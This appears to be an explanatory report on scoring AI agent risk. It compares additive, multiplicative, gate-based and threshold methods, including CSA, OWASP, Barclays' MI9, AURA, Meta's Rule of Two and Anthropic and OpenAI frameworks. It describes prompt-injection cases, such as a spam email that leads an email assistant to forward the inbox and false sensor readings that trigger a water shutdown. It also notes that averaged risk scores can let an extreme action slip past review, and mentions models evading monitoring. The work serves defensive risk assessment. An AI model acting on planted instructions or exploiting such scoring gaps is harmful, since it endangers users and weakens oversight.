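Suppose the grid controller could cause a blackout through its own error (probability 0.20), an attacker's takeover (0.10) or a faulty sensor (0.05). The chance of avoiding all three is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684, so the chance of a blackout is 0.316. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.35. If each probability were a tenth as large, the two answers would be 0.0347 and 0.035, so addition is a good shortcut for rare harms.

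Closing one route doesn't eliminate the risk, whereas it would if every factor were necessary. If the grid controller never made an error of its own, the chance of a blackout would still be 0.145. The formula fails if the routes share a cause. If one stolen password opened all three, the combined risk could be as low as 0.20, the probability of the most likely route.

Modeling most real systems requires both adding and multiplying. An agent's own error causes a blackout only if the agent has access to the switches and nobody intervenes, so the probability of a blackout by that route is a product. A careful modeler multiplies the probabilities along each route and then combines the results.

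### CBRA multiplies four ratings

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, uses multiplication to score AI systems that companies buy or run. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) gives this formula:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system. Permission covers what the system can read, change or delegate, and impact is the most harm it could plausibly do in one adverse scenario.

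Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) justifies multiplying on the practical ground that small improvements to controls can greatly reduce the total. For example, a system rated 3, 2, 3 and 3 scores 54, and requiring approval for its actions might lower autonomy from 2 to 1 and the score to 27. The score halves because the autonomy rating halves, regardless of how many harmful actions the approvals prevent. That reduction is too small if reviewers stop nine-tenths of harmful actions and too large if they approve requests out of habit.

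The range of the ratings is also unclear. The white paper's text describes a five-point scale, but its scoring table runs from 1 to 3. Its example of a high-risk agent, which can change access rules in a company's live systems, has ratings of 3, 2, 3 and 3 and a score of 48. Those ratings multiply to 54, and no four ratings of 1, 2 or 3 multiply to 48. The paper also describes Low, Medium and High tiers without giving their cutoffs. *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* reports ratings from 1 to 4, with Low ending at 6 and Medium at 24, but the alliance's own text does not confirm the range or the cutoffs.

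The length of the scale matters a great deal if those boundaries are right. The table counts all the possible combinations of four ratings.

| Ratings | Possible profiles | Low (1–6) | Medium (7–24) | High (25 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 81 | 27 | 39 | 15 (19%) |
| 1 to 4 | 256 | 31 | 105 | 120 (47%) |
| 1 to 5 | 625 | 35 | 153 | 437 (70%) |

The shares show that a company can't use the boundaries safely without knowing which scale they belong to. The shares don't predict how many real systems would be high-risk, because real systems will not be spread evenly over these profiles.

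On all three scales, a system with the highest rating on one factor and 1 on the others is Low. That includes a system with the highest permission rating, which can, for example, alter live systems, impersonate users or handle encryption keys. Few systems should combine that rating with 1s on the other factors, because the alliance defines impact as the harm possible given the permissions and autonomy the company has granted, so broad permissions should also raise the impact rating. But the formula then counts permission twice, once directly and once through impact.

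Autonomy also fits awkwardly with the alliance's aim of classifying systems by the worst that could happen. Human approval mostly makes a disaster less likely, and the disaster is just as severe if a reviewer misses the problem. Multiplying by autonomy makes sense for estimating expected loss, but much less sense for assessing the worst case.

The choice of factors can matter more than the choice between adding and multiplying. Multiplying the four agency levels ranks the grid controller last, below the game player. Under CBRA, an assessor using the three-point scale would probably rate the grid controller 3 for criticality, permission and impact and 1 for autonomy, giving 27. The game player would probably get 3 for autonomy and 1 for everything else, giving 3. Both methods multiply, but three of CBRA's factors concern consequences, and it leaves out generality and goal complexity.

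### AIVSS changed its formula

OWASP's AIVSS starts with a flaw's base score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It then adjusts that score using the sum of the agent's ten feature ratings. In version 0.5, OWASP averaged the two numbers:

score = (base + agent total) ÷ 2 × 0.97

The 0.97 is the default multiplier for a flaw that has a known working exploit but may not be in wide use by attackers. In version 0.8, OWASP instead used the agent's features to fill part of the gap between the base score and 10:

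score = base + (10 − base) × (agent total ÷ 10) × 0.97

This is the score before any reduction for safeguards. Both versions use the same example, in which malware on a technician's laptop sends false readings to an agent that runs a city's water treatment. The agent concludes that the water is contaminated and shuts off the supply. The flaw has a base score of 6.9 in both versions, but its final score rose from 5.8 in the earlier version to 9.2 in the later one.

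OWASP had also rated the agent's features higher the second time, raising their total from 5.0 to 7.5. Putting each total into each formula separates the effect of the higher ratings from the effect of the change in formula.

| Formula | Agent total 5.0 | Agent total 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (version 0.5) | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Filling the gap (version 0.8) | 8.4 | 9.2 |

With the old total, the new formula alone adds 2.6 points. The higher total then adds another 0.8.

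Averaging could wrongly make a flaw look less serious when it was in an agent. In another of OWASP's cases, an attacker corrupts a software library and takes complete control of any computer that starts an agent built on it. The base score was 9.3, but the agent's features totalled only 1.0, so the final score fell to 5.0. OWASP defended the reduction as correct because the attack was conventional and the agent's abilities did little to worsen it. That justifies adding very little to the score, but not removing almost half of it, since the attacker still controls the computer. The newer formula gives 9.4 with the same ratings.

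The newer formula has the same algebra as the one for independent routes. If p is the base score divided by 10 and q is the agent total divided by 10 and multiplied by 0.97, then the final score divided by 10 is

p + (1 − p)q = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

OWASP describes an agent's features as a "force multiplier" for a flaw, but adding the two treats them as separate routes to harm. In OWASP's example, a flaw exposes a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an autonomous agent, which could read the data and email it to a competitor. The agent's abilities matter here because the flaw exists, so they increase the harm from the flaw instead of creating a separate route to harm.

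OWASP's own results are inconsistent with amplification. The water agent's features total 7.5 and raise its base score by a third, from 6.9 to 9.2. In a case where an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal, the features total only 6.5, yet the score more than triples, from 2.1 to 7.1. The assistant gets the larger multiplier despite its lower feature total because its flaw was milder, which left more room for the score to rise.

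Filling gaps also narrows the range of scores. In version 0.8's ten worked cases, the base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but the final scores range only from 7.1 to 10.0. Seven of the final scores are in the Critical band, where they would all have the same priority.

A single feature can add very little to the score under either formula. In the water case, raising autonomy from none to full adds 0.49 points under version 0.5 and 0.30 under version 0.8. If the base score were 9.4, it would add only 0.06 under version 0.8. Yet the water agent caused the shutdown by acting without approval, and an operator who had to confirm the command might have checked the readings. Autonomy was therefore close to a necessary condition for the shutdown, which a small addition to the score does not reflect.

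OWASP can also account for approval by multiplying the whole score by 0.67 when safeguards are strong and validated. If an approval requirement qualifies as a strong safeguard and the assessor also rates autonomy as none, the water agent's score falls from 9.2 to 5.9, almost entirely because of the multiplier. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that the framework's designers agreed on and that still needs calibration against real deployments.

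### A bank score that uses both operations

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a score for agents in banks that combines a product with a sum:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer, to the tools score, which is capped at 20. The highest possible risk score is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, which has the strictest checks. Tier 2 begins at 15.2, and agents scoring lower are in Tier 3.

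With simple addition, an agent with many read-only tools can outscore one with greater impact and autonomy. The weights and the cap correct this. Narayanan and Nagaraj's inventory of 17 simulated agents includes a document indexer with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 tools that only read internal data. It also includes an agent that estimates the value of collateral, with an impact of 7, an autonomy of 3 and a tools score of 8. Adding the tools score to impact times autonomy, with no weights or cap, gives the indexer 2 + 30 = 32 and the collateral agent 21 + 8 = 29. Under the revised formula, the indexer scores 9.2 (Tier 3) and the collateral agent 15.8 (Tier 2).

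A smaller problem is that the cap gives the same tools score to an agent with forty tools for reading internal data and an agent with four tools for wire transfers.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also state that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier. They reason that tools can contribute at most 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, which is below the start of Tier 2. The claim holds for an agent with almost no score from impact and autonomy, but not for one near a tier boundary. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 has 12.6 points before counting tools, and fourteen tools for reading internal data would take it to 15.4 and into Tier 2. In the simulated inventory, seven of the 17 agents would be in a lower tier without their tools score.

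At the other extreme, an agent with the highest impact and tools scores gets only 14 if a person approves every action:

0.6 × (10 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 14

This puts it in Tier 3, which requires only a check on the distribution of an agent's outputs. Tier 1 agents must pass tests against hidden malicious instructions and extreme values for every tool setting, and an examination of at least 500 samples of their reasoning.

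Whether Tier 3 is right depends on how much harm the approvals prevent. The same agent's impact times autonomy is 50 with no review of individual actions and 10 with approval of every action. If these numbers are proportional to expected harm, approval has to prevent four-fifths of it. The agent reaches Tier 2 once the product is 12, or 24% of 50, so under the formula Tier 3 is right only if reviewers stop more than 76% of the harm. If they stop half, the product should be 25 and the score 23, well inside Tier 2.

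Reviewers might reach 76% if they see a few wire transfers a day, understand them and have time to refuse. They are less likely to reach it if they get hundreds of requests an hour, or if the agent supplies the only evidence they see. A single autonomy level can't distinguish these situations, because a person approves every action in all of them.

On a strict reading, the definitions exclude this agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate an impact of 10 with an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation, and such an agent cannot have an autonomy of 1. If a person with real authority acts on the agent's recommendations, their example impact rating is 5, which lowers the score to 11. Human oversight then lowers the score twice, through impact and through autonomy. The overlap would disappear if impact measured only the loss when a harmful action goes through,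 and autonomy accounted for the chance of stopping it.

### Replacing the formula with a table

For decades, car makers used the Risk Priority Number, which is the product of ratings for how severe a fault is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Their industry bodies later abandoned it. A fault rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 60, the same as one rated 3, 4 and 5, although only the first might kill someone. Scores range from 1 to 1,000, but only 120 values are possible.

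In 2019, the American and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with a lookup table called Action Priority. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection, but they look up the combination to get a high, medium or low priority. The table gives the most importance to severity, then occurrence, then detection, so a frequent minor fault can't get the same priority as a deadly one just because their ratings have the same product.

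The current version of CVSS, which supplies the base scores for AIVSS, also relies on a table. OWASP explains that CVSS sorts combinations of ratings into groups of similar severity, and experts judge how serious each group is. A calculation then lowers the score slightly if a flaw is less severe than the worst in its group. OWASP uses a formula to add its agent features to the CVSS score, so the experts' judgments don't cover combinations of a flaw and an agent. For version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP is also developing decision trees to use alongside the score.

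A table can express relationships that neither a sum nor a product can. For example, it could ignore autonomy for an agent that only observes and make it decisive for one that operates power switches. It doesn't need a common unit, because people judge whole combinations. The drawback is the number of judgements required. Four dimensions with six levels each have 1,296 combinations, too many for a committee to consider one by one. Reducing each dimension to three levels leaves 81, and a simple check can find any case where raising a level lowers the priority. A table still depends on the judgement of the people who fill it in, but anyone who disagrees can point to a particular entry.

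### An experiment to tell the models apart

None of the three groups supports its formula with an experiment that varies autonomy and access separately. The Cloud Security Alliance gives hypothetical examples, OWASP's ratings come from its own experts, and Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated their agents.

CSIS describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as an early example of significant capabilities and loss of control multiplying risk. That may be right, but incidents like this can't show on their own whether the factors add or multiply, because a sum and a product both predict a lot of harm when both factors are high. Telling them apart also requires cases in which only one factor is high.

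A suitable experiment would give the same model the same tasks and the same hidden malicious instructions under four conditions: read-only or write access, each with or without human approval of every action. Suppose harm occurs in 2% of runs with read-only access and approval, 6% with read-only access and no approval, and 10% with write access and approval. The additive and multiplicative models then predict different rates of harm for write access without approval.

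| Model | Calculation | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6% + 10% − 2% | 14% |
| Independent routes | 1 − (0.94 × 0.90 ÷ 0.98) | 13.7% |
| Multiplication | 6% × 10% ÷ 2% | 30% |

A result near 30% would favour multiplication. A result near 14% would favour one of the other two, but telling those two apart would require conditions in which harm is much more common.

The condition with the least harm needs the most runs because the multiplicative prediction divides by that condition's rate of harm. With 100 runs per condition, researchers would expect two harmful runs in that condition, and the standard error of the 30% prediction would be about 26 percentage points. With 1,000 runs per condition, the standard error would be about 8 points, so a result of 14% would be surprising if multiplication were correct.

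Harm should be measured in a real unit, such as dollars lost or the share of runs in which data leaked. If judges only rated each outcome from 1 to 5, recoding their ratings could turn a multiplicative pattern into an additive one. Including a weaker and a stronger model would test capability as a third factor. The people approving actions should also have a realistic workload, since an attentive volunteer with ten requests will probably catch more than an employee with five hundred.

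Records from companies that already use agents would be cheaper to collect, but they could be misleading. Companies tend to supervise agents closely when the stakes are high, so few records will show agents with wide access acting without approval. Agents with wide access may also appear safer than they are because people are watching them. Random assignment to the four conditions avoids both problems, and a simulated company network would let researchers include the most dangerous condition without risking real data.

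## When one extreme dimension is enough

Adding levels and multiplying them are both compensatory rules, meaning that a low level on one dimension can offset a high level on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, nothing can offset certain high levels. The simplest such rule takes an agent's highest level as its score.

Both approaches misrank the example agents. The mean ranks the grid controller last because its 1s for goal complexity and generality offset its 5 for efficacy. But an agent with one simple goal can still black out a city by opening the wrong switches. The highest-level rule corrects this ranking, but it ties the harmless game player with the grid controller and ranks both above the coding agent.

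### Between the average and the highest level

A power mean lets an assessor choose a rule between these two. The assessor raises each level to some power p, averages the results and takes the pth root:

score = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the score is the ordinary mean. As p increases, the score approaches the highest level. At p = 5, raising the grid controller's levels to the fifth power gives 32, 3,125, 1 and 1, so its efficacy accounts for 99% of the total. The average of these is 789.75, and the fifth root of that gives a score of 3.80.

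| Agent | Geometric mean | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 4 | p = 5 | p = 10 | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 3.46 | 3.50 | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.63 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Research assistant | 2.71 | 2.75 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 2.86 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Game player | 1.97 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.65 | 3.85 | 4.36 | 5 |
| Grid controller | 1.78 | 2.25 | 2.78 | 3.56 | 3.80 | 4.35 | 5 |

The grid controller's score equals the research assistant's at an exponent of 2 and passes the coding agent's between 4 and 5. The game player's score passes the coding agent's between 3 and 4, so raising the exponent creates the false alarm before it ranks the grid controller above the coding agent.

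No exponent puts the grid controller above the game player, because raising levels to a power recodes every dimension in the same way. The exponent determines how much an extreme level counts, but not whether an extreme in efficacy matters more than one in autonomy. Like any other recoding, it also needs a justification. An exponent of 5, for example, implies that the step from level 4 to level 5 is 68 times as large as the step from level 1 to level 2.

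Exponents below 1 have the opposite effect. As the exponent approaches 0, the power mean becomes the geometric mean, which for four levels is the fourth root of their product. The geometric mean penalises imbalance. This is useful in an index of good things such as the UN's Human Development Index, where a high income shouldn't fully make up for poor health. In an index of danger, the same penalty makes a lopsided agent look safer. The grid controller's score falls from 2.25 to 1.78, while the research assistant's falls only from 2.75 to 2.71 because its levels are nearly equal.

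Reversing the scale corrects this. If an assessor subtracts each level from 5, high numbers mean safety, and the grid controller's levels become 3, 0, 4 and 4. Their geometric mean is 0, the lowest possible safety score, compared with 1.4 for the coding agent and 2.2 for the research assistant. But the game player also scores 0, so reversing the scale brings back the false alarm.

With a large negative exponent, the lowest level dominates. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, proposes such a scale for autonomous AI, on which a system reaches a level only if it meets a minimum on every family of tasks, such as reasoning, planning and tool use. This makes sense for a claim of achievement, because a system that can't plan isn't generally intelligent, however well it reasons. It would fail as a measure of danger, because the grid controller and the game player would both get 1, and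 a developer could keep any agent's score low by leaving one ability weak. Chojecki treats the separate results as primary and a single score as optional.

### Two averages that can hide an extreme

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, developed at the bank Barclays, for supervising agents while they run. The system assigns agents to tiers using an Agency-Risk Index, the equally weighted average of three dimensions: autonomy, adaptability (how far an agent changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (how much it carries over between sessions). Each dimension has four criteria rated from 0 to 3, so the index is the total divided by 36.

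An agent with full marks for autonomy sets its own goals, finds its own tools and reports its decisions only afterwards. If it scores zero for adaptability and continuity, its index is 12 ÷ 36 = 0.33, which puts it in the second of four tiers, "semi-agentic", which ends at 0.50. An agent with zero for autonomy and full marks for the other two dimensions would score 0.67 and be one tier higher, even though a person has to approve everything it does. Few real agents will be this lopsided, but a fully autonomous agent can score up to six points on the other eight criteria and still be in the second tier.

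Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because each needs a different kind of oversight. Autonomy requires controls on what the agent may do, adaptability requires monitoring of its behaviour, and continuity requires oversight of what it stores. If so, a high autonomy rating should trigger those controls regardless of what the agent remembers, which is a better argument for keeping the dimensions separate than for averaging them. They also argue that a highly autonomous agent that doesn't adapt poses qualitatively different risks from a highly adaptive one that keeps no memory. Yet the index gives both agents 0.33 if each scores the maximum on its strong dimension and zero on the other two.

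In other parts of MI9, low ratings elsewhere don't offset a violation. Under one example rule, a bank transfer can count as a violation if no manager approves it within 60 seconds, even if the agent's other ratings are low. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in tests on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, but that result is for the whole monitoring system and doesn't establish that the average puts agents in the right tiers.

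*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action an agent is about to take. A language model or a person rates the action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy and reversibility, and the weighted average is converted to a score out of 100. Under the paper's sample thresholds, actions scoring below 30 proceed automatically and those scoring 60 or more go to a person.

Suppose ten dimensions have equal weight, and an action scores 1.0 on one of them and 0.1 on the other nine:

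(1.0 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10 = 0.19

The action scores 19 and goes ahead without review. Its one extreme risk would trigger a review only if the other nine ratings averaged at least 0.22. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest a weighting that has the same problem, with 50% for universal dimensions, 40% for industry-specific ones and 10% for action-specific ones. Under that weighting, an action could have the worst possible rating for the danger specific to it and still go ahead automatically.

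AURA partly addresses this by also calculating the variance of the ratings. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review of the outliers when the average is low but the variance is high. In the example, the variance is 0.073. Their concentration measure, which is the standard deviation multiplied by 200, is 54 out of a possible 100. An action rated 0.19 on all ten dimensions would have the same average but a concentration of 0, so the measure distinguishes the two.

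But the sample thresholds apply only to the average, so someone has to set a separate threshold for variance before variance can stop an automatic approval. In AURA's case study, a web agent is about to create an account for a user. The variance is 0.07, almost the same as in the example above, but the agent pauses for confirmation because the average is 58.

Variance is also an average, so adding dimensions reduces the effect of a single extreme rating. With one rating of 1.0 and thirty-nine of 0.1, the concentration falls to 28, although the extreme risk is just as bad. A gate that sends an action to a person if any rating reaches 0.8 would avoid this, and AURA lets users add such rules.

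### An average that never decides anything

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* takes the opposite position, that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Its tiers depend on both the highest of an agent's twelve ratings, each from 1 to 3, and their average:

| Tier | Condition |
|---|---|
| High | Any rating is 3 |
| Medium | The highest rating is 2, or the average is at least 1.5 |
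| Low | Every rating is 1, and the average is below 1.5 |

The average can't affect an agent's tier, although the paper defends it as a way to tell medium risk from low risk. For the average to be at least 1.5, some rating must be 2 or 3, and that rating has already put the agent in a higher tier. An agent's tier is therefore its highest rating, unless a separate autonomy question raises it.

The framework's seven illustrative profiles all fit this description. A decision-support system averages 1.42 but is in the high tier because it handles regulated data. An autocomplete tool for programmers averages 1.17 and is in the medium tier. Four of the seven profiles are in the high tier, and none is in the low tier.

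A highest-level rule with many dimensions will tend to fill the top tier. If each of the twelve had an independent 10% chance of a 3, the share of systems with at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72, or 72%.

With four dimensions, the share would be 34%. Real ratings are probably correlated, since an agent that reaches many systems can usually also affect many people. That would make the share smaller, but adding a dimension can still only raise a system's overall rating or leave it unchanged.

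High-tier controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may include approval by the board. An organisation that has to do all this for most of its agents will have less time for the dangerous ones. The paper acknowledges that critics may find the rule too restrictive, and mentions speech technology that the UK's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. It argues that early warnings give developers time to build guardrails, which will help useful products last. That is reasonable where a 3 indicates danger. But long-term memory alone is enough for a 3 on persistence, so an assistant that suggests recipes and remembers a user's tastes is in the same tier as a surgical robot.

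The rule is also sensitive to mistakes. Rating one dimension 3 instead of 1 moves the average by only 0.17, but it can move an agent from the low tier to the high one. If assessors wrongly gave a 3 in 2% of ratings, about 22% of harmless systems would end up in the high tier. A rating that is too low can also keep a dangerous agent out of the high tier. Under ARC's rubric, agents that can fully execute transactions get a 3 for action authority. But its illustrative transaction agent, a type that companies use to make purchases and payments, has a 1, the rating for read-only or advisory systems. A 3 would move it from the medium tier to the high one.

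### Dangerous combinations

For most dimensions of an agency profile, an extreme level cannot be dangerous by itself, although ARC's rule assumes that it can. The game player has full autonomy and is harmless. An agent that is very general or can plan elaborate projects does nothing on its own if it can only observe.

Efficacy comes closest to being enough on its own, because an agent with comprehensive control of a physical environment can do damage even under close supervision if it has a fault or obeys a bad instruction. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix doesn't include what is at stake. An agent with comprehensive control of a home aquarium could get the same score of 5 as one that controls a power grid.

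A gate on efficacy alone still makes practical sense because people can change an agent's autonomy quickly, sometimes without meaning to. If the grid controller's engineer stops paying attention, the controller loses the supervision that kept its autonomy at 2, even though nobody has changed the software. A gate on efficacy would already have applied to the agent. This argument assumes only that autonomy may rise later, not that high efficacy is always dangerous.

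Safety engineers use fault trees to analyze accidents that need several conditions. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that is enough to cause the accident, but would not be if any one of them were removed. For a plane with two engines and one fuel supply, losing the fuel supply is a minimal cut set for losing all power. Losing both engines is another, but losing one engine is not.

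An organisation can describe dangerous agents in the same way, by listing the lowest levels that are dangerous together. For the example agents, a reasonable gate would be:

efficacy of 4 or more, or autonomy of 4 or more with efficacy of 3 or more.

The grid controller meets the first condition and the coding agent meets the second. The research assistant and the game player meet neither. These two conditions classify all 1,296 possible profiles, so the organisation doesn't have to judge each one separately. Of those profiles, 504 qualify. Like other gates, the conditions also give the same results under any recoding.

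A weighted sum can sometimes produce the same classifications as a gate. This gate covers exactly the profiles for which efficacy plus a quarter of autonomy is at least 4, but the gate is easier to explain than the sum.

The equivalence fails when harm can arise in unrelated ways. Suppose an agent is dangerous if it has high autonomy and high efficacy, or if it has high goal complexity and high generality, because it could then plan crimes in almost any field for someone else to carry out. Suppose also that autonomy with goal complexity is harmless, as is efficacy with generality. Let a, e, c and g be the points that high autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality add to a score, and let t be the number of points needed to cross the threshold. The score would have to satisfy

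a + e ≥ t and c + g ≥ t, but a + c < t and e + g < t.

Added together, the first two conditions require the sum of all four to be at least 2t, but the last two require the same sum to be less than 2t. No weights can satisfy both requirements, even if the levels are recoded, so expressing this judgement takes something other than a sum, such as a list of combinations.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a gate with one combination of three properties. It is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something an agent reads take control of it. Meta wants agents to have at most two of these properties in any one session:

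- They process untrustworthy inputs.
- They have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- They can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages someone's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders, if it has no private data to send, or if a person checks each draft. Removing any one of the three properties stops the attack, so the combination is minimal in the fault-tree sense.

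The coding agent has all three properties if it reads web pages and has permission to change the company's software. The grid controller has access to a sensitive system and can change it, but if all its inputs are trustworthy, the Rule of Two doesn't require anyone to supervise it. That may be right for prompt injection, but it would be a bad policy for faults. Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Each type of accident therefore needs its own list of combinations of properties.

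### Votes with a veto, and counting rules

Gates can also be combined with a vote. ELECTRE TRI, one of a family of decision methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, sorts options into ordered classes by comparing each one with a reference profile at the boundary between two classes. An option enters the better class if a large enough weighted majority of criteria favour it and it doesn't fall too far short of the reference on any single criterion, which would trigger a veto.

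In a simplified version for agents, the reference level could be 3 on every dimension. An agent would be low-risk if at least three of its four levels were 3 or lower, but a veto would block that rating if its efficacy was two or more levels above the reference.

| Agent | Levels no higher than 3 | Veto | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 4 | No | Low risk |
| Game player | 3 | No | Low risk |
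| Grid controller | 3 | Yes | Higher risk |
| Coding agent | 2 | No | Higher risk |

The grid controller gets enough votes for the low-risk class, but the veto keeps it out. The coding agent doesn't get enough votes, even though it has no 5s, so a gate that checked only for 5s would have missed it. The designer still has to decide which dimensions get a veto. If autonomy had a veto too, the game player would also be in the higher class.

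A veto can be more gradual than a gate because it depends on how far a score is above each boundary. If there were a second boundary at level 4, the grid controller's efficacy would be only one level above it, so there would be no veto at that boundary and the controller would be in the middle class instead of the highest.

A counting rule is cruder because it depends only on how many dimensions are high. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) applies one to autonomy, generality and intelligence, where strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. There are no requirements for a system that is strong in none of them, and a system that is strong in one needs safety audits. If it is strong in two, national authorities must approve an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm. If it is strong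 in all three, the developer must supply a formal proof that the system meets its specifications. The standards also include a separate ban on systems that use more than 10²⁷ operations for training, until countries agree to lift it.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, counts as strong only in intelligence, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 only in generality. OpenAI's o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering, counts as strong in both. The institute argues that these properties are most dangerous together, and *Keep the Future Human* takes the same view.

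The institute's dimensions don't include power over the world, so the rule can still produce a false alarm like the one for the game player. The institute lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence, so MuZero would need the same approval as o3. The grid controller is narrow and closely supervised, so it would need only an audit if it matched human operators, and nothing if it didn't.

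Requiring two ratings of 3 for the high tier could make ARC less restrictive. Under the same assumptions, the share of systems in that tier would fall from 72% to 34%. But the rule would treat long-term memory combined with regulated data the same as full autonomy combined with authority to make payments, even though only the second combination lets an agent spend money unsupervised.

### Separate thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

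The largest AI developers have safety frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions as their models become more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic and OpenAI set separate thresholds for different dangers, so a model's weakness in biology can't offset its strength in hacking.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Two more cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The precautions differ too. Filters and access controls help stop people from using a model to make weapons, while compartmentalisation and code review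 make it harder for a model to sabotage its developer. Staff couldn't tell from a combined score which precautions to use.

Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Anthropic therefore considers catastrophic sabotage plausible at moderate autonomy when access and reliance are high enough. A threshold based only on extreme autonomy would miss such a system.

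The research threshold has the same structure as the gate for the example agents. It is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has separate tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. A model can reach the top cyber tier either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

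The top tier for loss of control describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect it evading control, so autonomy alone is not enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still uses alongside the newer document, tracks three areas of capability, none of which is long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy as a research topic that doesn't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

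In practice, a possible extreme capability in one area has been enough to trigger strict precautions. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not need a high rating in biology or a high average to then require its strictest security safeguards for all work involving those models. Many training and evaluation jobs had to wait until they met the new standard.

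Access still affected how OpenAI applied the precautions. The company extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and said it had considered some of its workloads the riskiest because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which is a practical reason to concentrate it on dangerous combinations.

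Separate thresholds can fail when a model is just below several of them. A model might be slightly too weak for the top cyber tier and slightly too easy to monitor for the top loss-of-control tier, yet still be able to break into a system and hide what it has done. OpenAI reduces this risk by using judgement as well as test results, and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Relying on judgement makes its decisions hard for outsiders to predict or check. A more transparent solution would be to add a threshold for the combination, so that reaching the second tier in both areas triggers precautions that neither would trigger alone.

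## Choosing weights and checking whether they matter

Separate thresholds need no weights, but an organisation that averages its levels has to decide how much each dimension counts. Even a plain average involves that decision, because it weights every dimension equally. People who rank countries by innovation, health or governance have dealt with this problem for decades. A widely used guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Weighting is the sixth of its ten steps, because the earlier steps affect what a weight can mean.

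### Before anyone chooses weights

The first step is a theoretical framework, which defines what the index measures. Statisticians can add cars and haircuts in gross domestic product because prices supply the weights. Agency has no prices to use as weights. A risk score could use expected losses in dollars instead, but a score for agency in general has no equivalent.

The framework should also keep causes apart from results. The OECD warns against an index of innovation performance that combines research spending with the number of new products. Averaging an agent's permissions with its record of incidents in an agency index would be the same mistake. An agent with dangerous permissions and no recorded incidents would get a middling score, and a reviewer couldn't infer either fact from it.

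The second step is selecting data, which often means accepting a proxy. An index builder who can't find out how many employees use a computer might count how many have access to one. Similarly, a company may know which permissions an agent has but not which ones it uses. Measures also need adjusting for size. An agent that takes a million actions a week will probably have more incidents than one that takes a hundred, even if each of its actions is safer.

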